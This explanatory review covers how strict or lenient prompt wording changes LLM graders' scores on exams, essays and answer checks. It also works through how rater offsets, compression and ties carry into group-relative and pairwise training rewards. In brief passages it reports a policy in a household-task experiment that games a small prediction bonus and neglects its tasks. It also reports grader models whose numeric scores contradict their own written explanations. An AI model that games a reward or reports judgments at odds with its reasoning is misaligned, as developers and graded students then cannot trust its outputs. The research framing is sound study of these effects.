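*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), from KAUST Academy in Saudi Arabia, is the most detailed study of such instructions. It used practical exams from two courses in which students wrote programs. In the computer vision exam, 570 students answered three questions worth 35 points. In the introductory machine learning exam, 1,038 students could earn about 65 points. Two humans independently marked every submission, and the researchers used the average of their marks as the reference. The two markers' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points in the first exam and 5.13 in the second.

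The AI raters were 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and several closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each rater received the question, the marking scheme, a model solution and the student's code. The researchers changed only a short preamble. The neutral version described the rater as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict version described a harsh one and told it to give the "MINIMUM defensible score" to any task that was incomplete or faulty, or that departed from the marking scheme. It also said, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Two other versions, called rigorous and exacting, asked for precision in applying the marking scheme but left out both of these rules. A fifth version was lenient.

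Habibullah and colleagues counted a rater as usable if its average error was less than about three times the difference between the two human markers, which meant 8 points on the computer vision exam. With the neutral preamble, all 17 open-weight models were usable, with average errors between 2.85 and 7.49 points. The strict preamble made 14 of the 17 unusable. Human markers gave an average of about 26 points, but Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave nearly every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56. The rigorous and exacting preambles were each tested on 13 open-weight models, and each made only two unusable.

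Larger models were not consistently less affected. The average error of the largest, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rose only from 3.14 to 3.78 points. But the error of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02, far more than that of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which rose from 5.68 to 7.92.

The closed models became harsher under the strict preamble but stayed usable. The average error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5, and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5. The cheap Gemini Flash-Lite is the one closed model with published rank correlations for both the neutral and the strict preamble, and the strict one mostly lowered its scores without changing their order. Its total scores fell by almost 4 points, but their rank correlation with the human totals only fell from .84 to .83. On the second question, the correlation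 fell more, from .65 to .59.

### Rules that withhold credit

The strict preamble combined a harsh tone with two rules, and either could have made the scores less accurate. To test them separately, Habibullah and colleagues first kept both rules and changed only the adjective describing the teaching assistant. Switching between "strict", "rigorous" and "fair" changed the five models' average errors by between 0.9 and 2.2 points, in no consistent direction. With a "fair" assistant and the two rules, Mistral-Small-24B still gave almost everyone zero. The researchers then added "harsh" to the neutral preamble without the rules, and no model's average error rose by more than a point.

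They then tested the rules one at a time on three models. In the table, an average error of 26 means the model gave every student zero or close to it.

| Preamble | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Harsh assistant, no rules | 9.4 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Harsh assistant, minimum-score rule | 15.6 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Harsh assistant, no-partial-credit rule | 12.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
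| Harsh assistant, both rules | 20.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Harsh wording alone added less than two points to each model's error. The ban on partial credit was enough to make two of the models give everyone zero. The minimum-score rule raised the third model's error more than the ban did. On the machine learning exam, the same rule raised each model's error the most.

The ban on partial credit contradicts the marking scheme, which awards points for each completed part of a task. It also depends on whether the program runs, which the raters could not check because they saw the student's code but not its output and could not execute it. A rater that assumes untested code does not run would give zero to a lot of good work, although the researchers did not test whether this was the reason.

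Habibullah and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors caused by the strict preamble without removing it, using the first 100 students and four of the models whose marking it had made much worse. Having the models mark one line of the scheme at a time helped only GLM-4-32B, whose average error fell from 8.90 to 5.01. Llama-3.1-8B went from giving zero for every question to giving zero for every line. In a second method, each model marked the work once with the strict preamble and once with the neutral one, then settled the differences with the neutral preamble. This brought the errors back to about their neutral levels, but took three times as much computation as using the neutral preamble alone. Fine-tuning on human marks worked much better.

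### Three patterns behind one kind of average

When a rater scores nearly everyone too low, its average error is simply the average number of points it takes away. It doesn't show who lost them. Habibullah and colleagues therefore looked at the students who got zero on the first question and checked how many of them got any points on the second. This divided the 17 open-weight models and two Gemini models into three groups:

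- Blanket zeros (five models). The rater gave zero on the first question to most or all of the students, and nearly all of those students got zero on the second question too.
- One question zeroed (five models). Between 24% and 77% of students got zero on the first question, but more than half of them got points on the second.
- Uniform severity (nine models, including both Gemini models). Few students got zero, and marks were lower across the board.

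The second group shows why the average error is a poor guide. GLM-4-32B had a lower average error than Gemma-3-27B (9.66 points against 11.55), but it gave 273 of the 570 students zero on the first question, while Gemma gave none of them zero. Gemma's marks were too low, and adding points might make them reasonable. With GLM, a student could lose a third of the available marks or only a few, depending on whether the first question got a zero.

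In the terms used earlier, uniform severity is closest to a shift. Blanket zeros are an extreme pile-up that removes nearly all the information in the scores. GLM-4-9B still gave a few students points, but its totals correlated at only .19 with the human totals. Zeroing a single question causes both a pile-up and a change of order, since two equally good students can end up 12 points apart.

Some of the raters gave scores that contradicted their own explanations. The researchers read the explanations that two Qwen models gave for their zeros on the first question. In 20% of one model's cases and 43% of the other's, the explanation listed points that the student had earned. Both human raters gave one student the full 12 points. One model's explanation awarded that student 10 points, but the model returned a score of 0.

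Such cases suggest that the model follows the marking scheme when it writes the explanation and the ban on partial credit when it fills in the score. Habibullah and colleagues removed the detailed breakdown of points from the prompt, which should have reduced errors if conflicting instructions were the cause, because less would remain to conflict with the ban. Instead, all five models they tested became less accurate, and GLM-4-32B's average error rose from 9.66 to 15.58. With the neutral preamble, the same change made little difference. The breakdown may have limited the errors by giving the models partial totals to work from. On the second exam, however, removing it clearly hurt only two of the five models, so the cause remains uncertain.

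### When harshness improves the marks

On the machine learning exam, the same strict preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. The researchers raised the limit for a usable model to an average error of 15.7 points on this exam, to match the larger disagreement between the human markers. The preamble pushed four models past that limit, including Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave every student zero.

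The results differ between the exams mainly because the raters started with different biases on each. With the neutral preamble, most of the open-weight models scored the computer vision exam too low, so extra harshness made their marks less accurate. But 15 of the 17 scored the machine learning exam too high. The more generous a model was with the neutral preamble, the more the strict preamble tended to help it, with a correlation of −.73 between the initial signed error and the change in average error.

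| Rater, machine learning exam | Signed error, neutral | Signed error, strict | Average error, neutral | Average error, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +10.4 | −1.6 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +9.1 | +0.1 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | +3.7 | −3.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.9 | −9.6 | 4.7 | 10.2 |

The strict preamble corrected Gemma-3-12B's average score to within a tenth of a point. However, its marks for individual students were still off by 6.8 points on average, more than the 5.1 points by which two humans disagreed. The instruction removed most of the excess generosity but contained no information about which students deserved higher or lower marks.

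The strict preamble halved Qwen3-Coder-30B's average error on this exam, but on the computer vision exam it raised the same model's average error from 4.5 to 14.9 points out of 35. A teacher who tested the preamble only on this exam might wrongly conclude that it makes the model a better marker in general.

The strict preamble lowered Qwen3-235B's scores by about 7 points, enough to matter to students near a pass mark. Its signed error went from 3.7 points too high to 3.4 points too low. Habibullah and colleagues call the model indifferent to the preamble because its average error hardly changed, but that happened only because the model ended up about as far below the human marks as it had been above them. GPT-5.5 showed a smaller shift of the same kind, from 1.2 points too high to 1.4 too low, while its average error changed by less than 0.2.

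### What the lenient preamble did

In most cases, the lenient preamble changed the closed models' scores at least as much as the strict one did. The table shows signed errors, in points.

| Rater | Vision exam: neutral | Strict | Lenient | Machine learning exam: neutral | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.8 | −2.1 | +0.8 | +1.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.7 | −4.3 | +1.1 | +1.2 | −1.4 | +5.8 |
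| GPT-5.4 | −4.5 | −6.8 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −3.6 | +7.9 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.8 | −5.4 | +4.0 | +6.0 | −7.8 | +17.8 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the lenient preamble raised a model's scores by more than the strict one lowered them. The exception was Flash-Lite on the machine learning exam, where the lenient preamble still did more harm because the model was already too generous. Flash-Lite was the only closed model that either preamble made unusable. GPT-5.4 was too harsh on the computer vision exam, and the lenient preamble reduced its average error from 4.7 to 2.7 points.

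Flash-Lite was less sensitive to the instructions when it could reason before it answered. On the machine learning exam, the strict preamble lowered its scores by 13.8 points without reasoning and by 3.0 with it. Reasoning made much less difference on the computer vision exam, where scores fell by 3.7 points without it and 3.1 with it.

Sixteen of the open-weight models also received the lenient preamble. On the computer vision exam, it reduced the average error of eight models, increased that of the other eight and made none unusable. On the machine learning exam, it increased the average error of 15 of the 16 and made six unusable, compared with four for the strict preamble. Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B gave average scores of about 57 and 56 out of 65, while the humans gave about 30.

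Part of this contrast arises because the scale leaves more room for error in one direction than the other. Human markers gave the computer vision exam an average of 26 out of 35, so a rater that gave every student full marks would be only 9 points too generous on average, while one that gave everyone zero would be 26 points too harsh. On the machine learning exam, the human average was less than half the maximum, and a generous rater could be wrong by 35 points. Strict instructions can therefore look more dangerous than lenient ones just because most of the work is good.

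### Strict and lenient raters in debate

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested strict and lenient instructions on six fairly small models, which scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The strict essay prompt told the model to assume the essay had flaws and to give no more than 3 on a criterion without specific evidence of quality. The lenient one told it to recognise potential and give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw.

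Some developers hope to balance scores by combining raters with opposite tendencies, much as McManus and colleagues wanted to pair a severe medical examiner with a lenient one. Song and colleagues therefore also had a strict rater debate a lenient one. Both scored the text independently, then read each other's scores and reasons four times and could revise their own scores each time. The final score was the average of the two raters' last scores.

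| Rater | Essays: average score | Essays: rank correlation with humans | Summaries: average score | Summaries: rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| One neutral rater | 3.35 | .504 | 3.94 | .458 |
| One strict rater | 2.73 | .499 | 3.67 | .447 |
| One lenient rater | 3.57 | .478 | 4.23 | .417 |
| Strict and lenient raters, debating | 2.90 | .424 | 3.83 | .409 |
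| Two neutral raters, debating | 3.25 | .451 | 3.96 | .447 |

On average, the strict role lowered the essay scores by 0.61 points but hardly changed the order of the essays. The small drop in rank correlation could easily be due to chance (p = .54). The role seems to have shifted the scores down by similar amounts, although a rank correlation can't rule out some compression, and the study does not report the spread of the scores. The effect differed greatly between models. The strict role more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's typical error on essays but barely affected that of Gemma-3-4B.

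An instruction's effect is the difference between a rater's scores with and without it. By this measure, the lenient role in Song and colleagues' study raised essay scores by 0.23 points, a little over a third as much as the strict role lowered them. It raised summary scores by 0.29, slightly more than the strict role lowered them, but this comparison is less fair because the "neutral" prompt for summaries asked for a "strict and consistent" evaluator and so probably lowered the starting point. Even so, the lenient effect was not tiny, which fits the results from the programming exams. Song and colleagues put it at only about a tenth of the strict effect because they measured both from the human average, and the neutral rater already scored below the humans.

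The lenient role also brought scores closer to the human ones on average but made their order slightly worse. The human scores were high, so a generous rater had an advantage. The instruction to give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw may have created more ties among weaker texts, a form of compression, but the study did not examine this.

In the debates, the strict rater had more influence than the lenient one. The midpoint between their scores would have averaged 3.15 for the essays and 3.95 for the summaries, but the actual averages were 2.90 and 3.83. Debate also worsened the ranking of the essays more than the strict role did alone. Part of that effect came from debate itself, since two neutral raters debating also ranked the essays less well than one neutral rater.

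The researchers suspected that the raters might be anchoring on each other's numbers, as people often do. But when they hid the numbers and left only the reasons, the averages fell even lower, to 2.77 and 3.67, and the raters ended up further apart. Anchoring on low numbers therefore can't be the main explanation. Giving the two roles to different models didn't solve the problem either. None of the four combinations tested came closer to the human scores than the best single neutral rater.

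The wording of the debate prompts may have favoured the strict side. The essay prompts required the lenient rater to lower any high score it had given without evidence, but only allowed the strict rater to raise a score that was too low. The summary prompts were more balanced, and the debate scores for summaries fell only half as far below the midpoint. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two tasks differ in other ways. Debate also did not make every model stricter. Over the rounds of debate on essays, GPT-4o-mini's average score fell from 3.08 to 2.45, while Gemma-3-27B's stayed between 3.50 and 3.57.

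### Does a correct answer protect the rater?

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found much smaller effects with small models that checked answers. The rater saw a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and common sense, and each condition involved 64,824 verdicts. The researchers gave five raters six personas, short descriptions of a character to adopt. The strict persona was a highly critical academic reviewer who lowered the score when uncertain, and the lenient one was a supportive teacher who gave partial credit.

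When the two most accurate raters had to answer immediately, personas barely changed their accuracy. Qwen3-14B was right 89.5% of the time without a persona and 89.4% with either the strict or the lenient persona. Phi-4 went from 89.6% to 89.8% with the strict persona and 89.3% with the lenient one. Personas affected weaker raters more. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% with the lenient persona because it began accepting wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Phi-4-mini fell from 87.6% to 75.7% with the strict persona when it could reason at length first, because it began rejecting correct answers.

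Reasoning had mixed effects on this sensitivity. It made Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B more responsive to personas, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B less so.

The best raters may have been steady because the task left little room for severity. If the correct answer is 42 and the student wrote 42, strict and lenient raters should both accept it. An essay or a half-finished program, however, can have many defensible scores. Banning partial credit can remove most of a student's marks on a programming exam, but it has no effect when the only options are correct and incorrect.

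Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough comparison. With the strict preamble, it gave every student zero on the programming exams. With the strict persona and an immediate verdict, its accuracy in checking answers fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The lenient persona lowered its accuracy on the same task by about 10 points, so a correct answer in the prompt reduces differences in severity but does not eliminate them.

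A reference is not enough. The raters in the programming study had a model solution and still gave everyone zero. Habibullah and colleagues found that the model solution made Gemini Flash-Lite harsher. With the neutral preamble, removing the solution moved its scores from 1.8 points too low to 3.3 points too high on the computer vision exam, and from 6.0 to 12.2 points too high on the machine learning exam. A program can be correct without resembling the model solution, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often took marks off for harmless differences such as variable names. If a reference protects the rater, it probably does so only when it settles the verdict, as a final number does.

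The steadiness may also be partly due to how Laddha and colleagues measured it. They report accuracy under each persona, but not false acceptances and false rejections, which can change in opposite directions without affecting accuracy. Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed within 0.08 percentage points across all six personas, so such changes are unlikely to have cancelled out for every one, but a smaller change in severity could have gone unnoticed.

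The instructions also differed. The answer-checking prompt told the rater to look only at the final answer, so the persona's advice about style and missing steps mostly did not apply. The strict persona also had no rule as drastic as the ban on partial credit, and harsh wording without such rules had little effect on the programming exams either. None of the three studies gave the same model the same credit-withholding rule on both kinds of task, so their results cannot separate the effect of having a clear correct answer from the effect of milder instructions.

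## When a severity shift cancels out in training and when it does not

A strict instruction can take a similar number of points from most pieces of work, as it did with Gemini Flash-Lite on the computer vision exam. It can also make the rater give everyone zero, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B. Either would be unfair to students. In group-relative training, a uniform loss of points doesn't affect the policy, because it cancels out when scores are converted into a training signal. But if every score is zero, there is no training signal for the policy to learn from.

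### Why a constant shift disappears

Group-relative training compares several responses to one prompt by converting each response's reward, r, into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push.

Suppose the rater adds the same constant, c, to every reward in the group. The group mean also rises by c, so the top of the fraction becomes (r + c) − (mean + c), which equals r − mean. The standard deviation depends only on distances from the mean, so it doesn't change either. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for any part of the reward that all responses to a prompt share. The proof covers severity as well as leniency, since c can be negative.

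Now suppose the rater multiplies every reward by a positive number, a. The distance from the mean becomes a × (r − mean) and the standard deviation also becomes a times as large, so a cancels. (Developers usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is slightly inexact when the scores are almost equal.)

The table shows four responses that deserve 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10.

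| Rater | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.58 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Two points too severe | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.58 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Half the spread | 5, 5.5, 6.5, 7 | 6 | 0.79 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Three points too lenient, maximum of 10 | 7, 8, 10, 10 | 8.75 | 1.30 | −1.35, −0.58, 0.96, 0.96 |

To cancel, the offset only has to be the same within a group. A rater can be harsh on legal questions and generous with poems, and both offsets cancel as long as every group contains responses to a single prompt. A sudden change in severity between groups cancels too, so if a developer replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the much harsher Sonnet 4.6 after one group and before the next, the fall in the average score would not affect the advantages.

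By the same algebra, standardizing the rewards cancels the effect of measuring a rater's severity and adding the missing points back before training. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this happens to any correction that only multiplies the rewards by one constant and adds another.

Range compression can do more harm than the third row shows. If the rater can only give whole numbers and rounds halves up, its scores become 5, 6, 7 and 7, and the two best responses tie. The rater's random errors may also stay the same size while the real differences shrink. Dividing by a small standard deviation then enlarges the errors along with the differences.

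### Pairs of responses

A constant shift also cancels when developers train on pairs. A common method gives the better response a score s₁ and the worse one a score s₂, and trains the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

The function σ converts the difference s₁ − s₂ into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding c to both scores leaves this difference unchanged, and therefore the loss too. Multiplying both scores by a constant changes the loss, because the formula does not divide by the spread of the scores.

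A reward model trained only on pairs therefore has no fixed zero point. It can output 2 and 3 for a pair of responses or 102 and 103 and fit the data equally well. Han and colleagues used the pairwise loss to train a model that rates reasoning, but they also trained it to match rubric scores from another language model. Any offset in those scores has no effect on the pairwise part of the training, but the model learns it from the other part.

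Developers often use an AI rater's scores only to decide which response in a pair is better. Any change that preserves the order of the scores, even one that lowers some scores more than others, then produces the same pairs. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a rubric score that is used this way and can also be the reward in the group-relative formula. A rater that took one point from a weak response and three from a strong one could leave the same response preferred in every pair and still distort the advantages calculated with that formula.

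The main weakness of building pairs from scores is that the scores can tie. In an experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a model called Flash gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9. About half of the pairs built from those scores were ties. When the same model ranked descriptions directly, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

### Ceilings and floors

A shift stops being constant when it pushes scores against the end of the scale. In the last row of the table, the shift adds three points to every score except the best response's, which reaches the top of the scale after two. The two best responses now have the same advantage, 0.96, so training still favours both over the others but no longer favours the best over the second-best. The second-best response's advantage is also too high, since it should be 0.63.

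Severity can also create ties at the bottom of the scale. A rater that subtracts five points and cannot go below zero gives 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the two worst responses tie. Whether leniency or severity does more damage depends on where the policy's responses lie on the scale. As the policy improves, more of its responses score near the maximum, and a generous offset that was harmless early in training can start to hide differences between them.

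Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found this problem in machine translation. AI raters that scored each translation by itself often gave the maximum score to several translations of clearly different quality, so the advantages vanished. They attribute the ties to raters missing subtle differences and plausible-looking errors, rather than to a generous standard. Ties from either cause have the same effect on training, and a generous offset would add more of them.

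Their solution was to show the rater all the translations in a group at once. On average across their external tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70.1% when it saw them together. On a set of difficult Chinese and English passages, the figure rose from 51.3% to 88.9%. The measure counts a tie as an error unless the translations are equal in quality, so some of the gain comes from breaking ties. Scores given this way can be compared only within a group. The same translation may get a 6 in a strong group and a 9 in a weak one, so an offset across groups has little meaning.

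Models differ in how close their scores come to the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models rated solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while Qwen3-235B's scores clustered near 10. Two other prompts, tried with the GPT-OSS models, changed the level of the scores but hardly changed their order, with rank correlations above .9. Most of that change would cancel in training. However, each score in this test was the average of 64 readings, and a single reading would give a less stable order.

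On the programming exams, hundreds of students answered the same questions, much as a policy writes many responses to one prompt. GLM-4-32B's marks under the strict preamble would probably have done more harm as rewards than Llama-3.1-8B's zeros, because GLM-4-32B gave zero to some students but not to others whose work was equally good. Advantages calculated from its marks would have differed between answers of the same quality.

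### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a pass-or-fail rater, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let f be the share of wrong responses that the rater accepts and m the share of correct responses that it rejects. If a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt are correct, the average reward is:

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − m)p

With J = 1 − f − m, this becomes:

average reward = f + J × p

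A correct response earns f + J on average and a wrong one earns f, where f is the rater's false-acceptance rate. If a fraction p of the group's responses are correct, the expected average reward is f + Jp. Subtracting this average leaves a correct response with J(1 − p) and a wrong one with −Jp, which is J times what a perfect rater would give them. This is why Gupta and Joshi say that the group's average removes the false-acceptance rate while J scales the signal.

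For example, suppose a lenient rater accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, while a severe rater accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of correct ones. Both have a J of 0.6. If half the policy's responses are correct, the average reward is 0.6 under the lenient rater and 0.4 under the severe one. After each rater's average is subtracted, correct responses get 0.3 on average and wrong responses get −0.3 under both raters. Under a perfect rater, they would get 0.5 and −0.5.

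J is also the difference between the pass rates for correct and wrong work. This difference usually shrinks when a rater becomes very lenient or very severe. Training therefore removes the general level of a lenient rater's rewards but doesn't restore the information the rater lost by passing too much. If J is zero, verdicts carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong responses.

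Two raters with the same J can still have different effects when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is J divided by that standard deviation, which depends on how many responses the rater passes. The lenient and severe raters in the example have the same gap when half the responses are correct, but when 90% are correct, the gap is 1.64 for the lenient rater and 1.25 for the severe one.

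### Groups with no signal

If every response in a group passes, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every response fails. When there is no other reward, the policy then learns nothing from the group, despite the money spent generating and scoring it.

The table gives the chance of this for groups of eight, assuming that the rater's errors on different responses are independent.

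| Rater | Pass rate at 90% true success | All eight pass | Pass rate at 10% true success | All eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (30% false acceptances, 10% false rejections) | 84% | 25% | 36% | 3% |
| Severe (10% false acceptances, 30% false rejections) | 64% | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Perfect | 90% | 43% | 10% | 43% |

In the first two rows, leniency wastes more groups on easy prompts, while severity wastes more on hard ones. A policy just starting to learn a difficult skill could therefore gain little from a severe rater, because the rater may fail all of the policy's rare successes.

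The number of groups with no signal isn't a good measure of harm by itself, because the perfect rater has the most of them. When all eight responses in a group are correct, there is no difference in correctness to learn. A severe rater often creates a difference by failing one of them, and the policy then learns from the rater's mistake. Gupta and Joshi also note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier is right.

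The groups that do give a signal also differ in quality. On easy prompts, where 90% of responses are truly correct, 44% of the responses that the lenient rater fails are really wrong, compared with 25% of those that the severe rater fails. With the standard formula, the lenient rater's average push towards correct responses on these prompts is about 15% stronger, even counting the groups with no signal. On hard prompts the severe rater has the same advantage, because more of the responses it passes are really correct.

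An experiment by Rad and colleagues supports this. They trained a small model to write programs, using groups of eight programs per problem and deliberately corrupted verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the test problems. The severe rater rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, while the lenient rater accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones, so both had a J of 0.3. If the success rate had been 13% on every problem, the severe rater would have left about 73% of groups with no training signal and the lenient one about 9%. Yet after training, the model solved 16.0% of the test problems with the severe rater and 14.6% with the lenient one.

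Groups with no signal still waste computation, so developers try to avoid them. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the policy only on groups whose rewards are not all equal. Under this rule, the rater's severity also influences which prompts the policy learns from. The rule drops more easy prompts when the rater is lenient and more hard prompts when the rater is severe.

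Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained models only on maths problems that the models had already answered correctly eight times out of eight. Standard GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9. Having the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group raised it to 31.5. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 35.8 to 38.7 with standard GRPO and to 41.2 with the wrong solutions.

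They also tried adding imaginary zeros to the rewards before calculating the mean, so when all eight responses pass, each gets the same positive advantage. With three zeros, Qwen3-1.7B reached 30.7, but Qwen3-4B reached only 35.9, below standard GRPO. In the experiment, all the passing answers matched the known solutions. The approach would be riskier with a lenient rater, which may pass all eight responses even when some are wrong, and the imaginary zeros would then reinforce the wrong answers too.

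### Severity that differs within a group

An offset cancels only if it is the same for every response in the group. If a policy writes two formal and two casual responses to a prompt, and the rater takes three points off anything casual, the offset does not cancel.

| Response | Deserved score | Advantage it should have | Rater's score | Advantage it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, weaker | 6 | −1.00 | 6 | 0.28 |
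| Formal, better | 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 1.39 |
| Casual, weaker | 6 | −1.00 | 3 | −1.39 |
| Casual, better | 8 | 1.00 | 5 | −0.28 |

Training now encourages the weaker formal response and discourages the better casual one. The rater still scores the better response higher within each style, so the policy learns something about quality as well as learning to write formally. If all four responses had been casual, the penalty would have cancelled out. The bias therefore affects training most while the policy still uses both styles, and its effect fades only as one of them disappears.

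Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, express this as a formula that splits a response's advantage into two parts. The first compares the response with the average for its category, and the second compares that category with the rest of the group. Severity towards a category affects the second part. Their policy proposed ways to improve software systems, and a verifier predicted how useful each proposal would be. Some types of proposal regularly earned higher rewards, so the policy proposed them more often and they received still more reinforcement.

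A more accurate verifier made the concentration worse. The most common type of proposal made up 49.1% of the total with the least accurate of three verifiers and 62.5% with the most accurate. The favoured proposals may have deserved their higher scores, at least in the short term, so this isn't evidence of unfair severity. But the formula treats deserved and undeserved advantages the same way, so a groundless preference for one type would also reinforce itself.

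Severity can also depend on the quality of the response. In two of Sunkavalli's sets of English essays, the AI raters were harsher on better essays. If a rater gives scores of 4, 5, 5 and 5 to responses that deserve 4, 5, 7 and 8, the last three tie, although none of the scores is near the end of the scale.

A difference in severity between raters does not cancel out if they score different responses in the same group. Rater A and Rater B from the first section agree about quality, but Rater B scores everything three points lower. If Rater A scores the responses that deserve 4 and 5, and Rater B scores those that deserve 7 and 8, the results are 4, 5, 4 and 5, so the best response ties with the second-worst. Assigning raters at random would prevent a consistent bias but add noise to every group. Having one rater score the whole group avoids the problem, as does having both raters score every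 response and averaging their scores.

Gupta and Joshi report a related result from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), in which researchers deliberately reversed some verdicts. Reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of training without errors, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that reversing a whole group preserves its ties. If eight correct responses are all marked wrong, their advantages are still zero, but if only one is marked wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct response.

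### Ratings combined with other rewards

Developers often add other terms to the rating, such as a penalty for long responses. A constant offset in the rating then still cancels, but a change in the rating's spread no longer does. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an added length term has a fixed weight in the advantage, however much the ratings differ. If the ratings are close, length can decide which response gets the higher combined score.

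Suppose the responses that deserve 4, 5, 7 and 8 have length penalties of 0, 0, 2 and 2. With accurate ratings, the rewards are 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the best response still has the highest reward. A rater that halves the spread gives 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7, which become 5, 5.5, 4.5 and 5 after the penalties. The response that deserves a 5 now has the highest reward, and the one that deserves a 7 has the lowest. Without the length penalties, the compression would have cancelled completely.

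If the developer multiplies the rating by another term, even a constant offset matters. Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that is smaller for longer responses. Suppose a long response has a rating of 6 and a factor of 0.5, and a shorter one has a rating of 4 and a factor of 0.7. The rewards are 3.0 and 2.8, so the long response wins. If a lenient rater adds three points to both ratings, the rewards become 4.5 and 4.9, and the shorter response wins. The ratings are still two points apart, but the length factor has more effect because it multiplies larger numbers.

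Han and colleagues also use the rating as a multiplier. In their system, one model writes the reasoning and a second, fixed model uses it to answer. Half the reward depends on whether the answer is right. The other half is the rating of the reasoning multiplied by its measured benefit to the second model. A more generous rater therefore gives more weight to differences in benefit. When the reasoning does harm, the benefit is negative, so a more generous rating lowers the reward.

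Dividing by the standard deviation can be dangerous when every attempt in a group gets the same main reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a model carried out simulated household tasks and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. It also earned a small bonus for correctly predicting what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus and an equally small penalty for invalid actions could differ, and the division scaled those differences up to the usual size of an advantage. If four failed attempts have bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34, the same as if the bonuses were ten times larger.

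Wang tried three weights for the bonus, from 0.01 to 0.1. In every case the model learned to make its surroundings predictable instead, and it completed 1% of tasks or fewer. Removing only the division brought its success rate back to that of a model trained without the bonus. The failures in this experiment were real, but an AI rater that is too severe would produce more groups in which every attempt is marked as a failure. A rater that gives every attempt full marks would also leave the outcome to smaller terms such as the bonus.

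### Training without group normalization

Some developers subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. A constant offset in the scores still cancels, but a change in their scale does not. A rater that spreads its scores half as widely halves every advantage, so the policy learns more slowly from the prompts that rater scores. For pass-or-fail rewards, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under Dr. GRPO, rating errors multiply the average update by exactly J, whatever the mix of false acceptances and false rejections.

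Leaving out the division avoids the problem that Wang found. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a rater trained without it. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts chose the same response, so their rewards differed only because of small differences in calibration, which the developers did not want to magnify.

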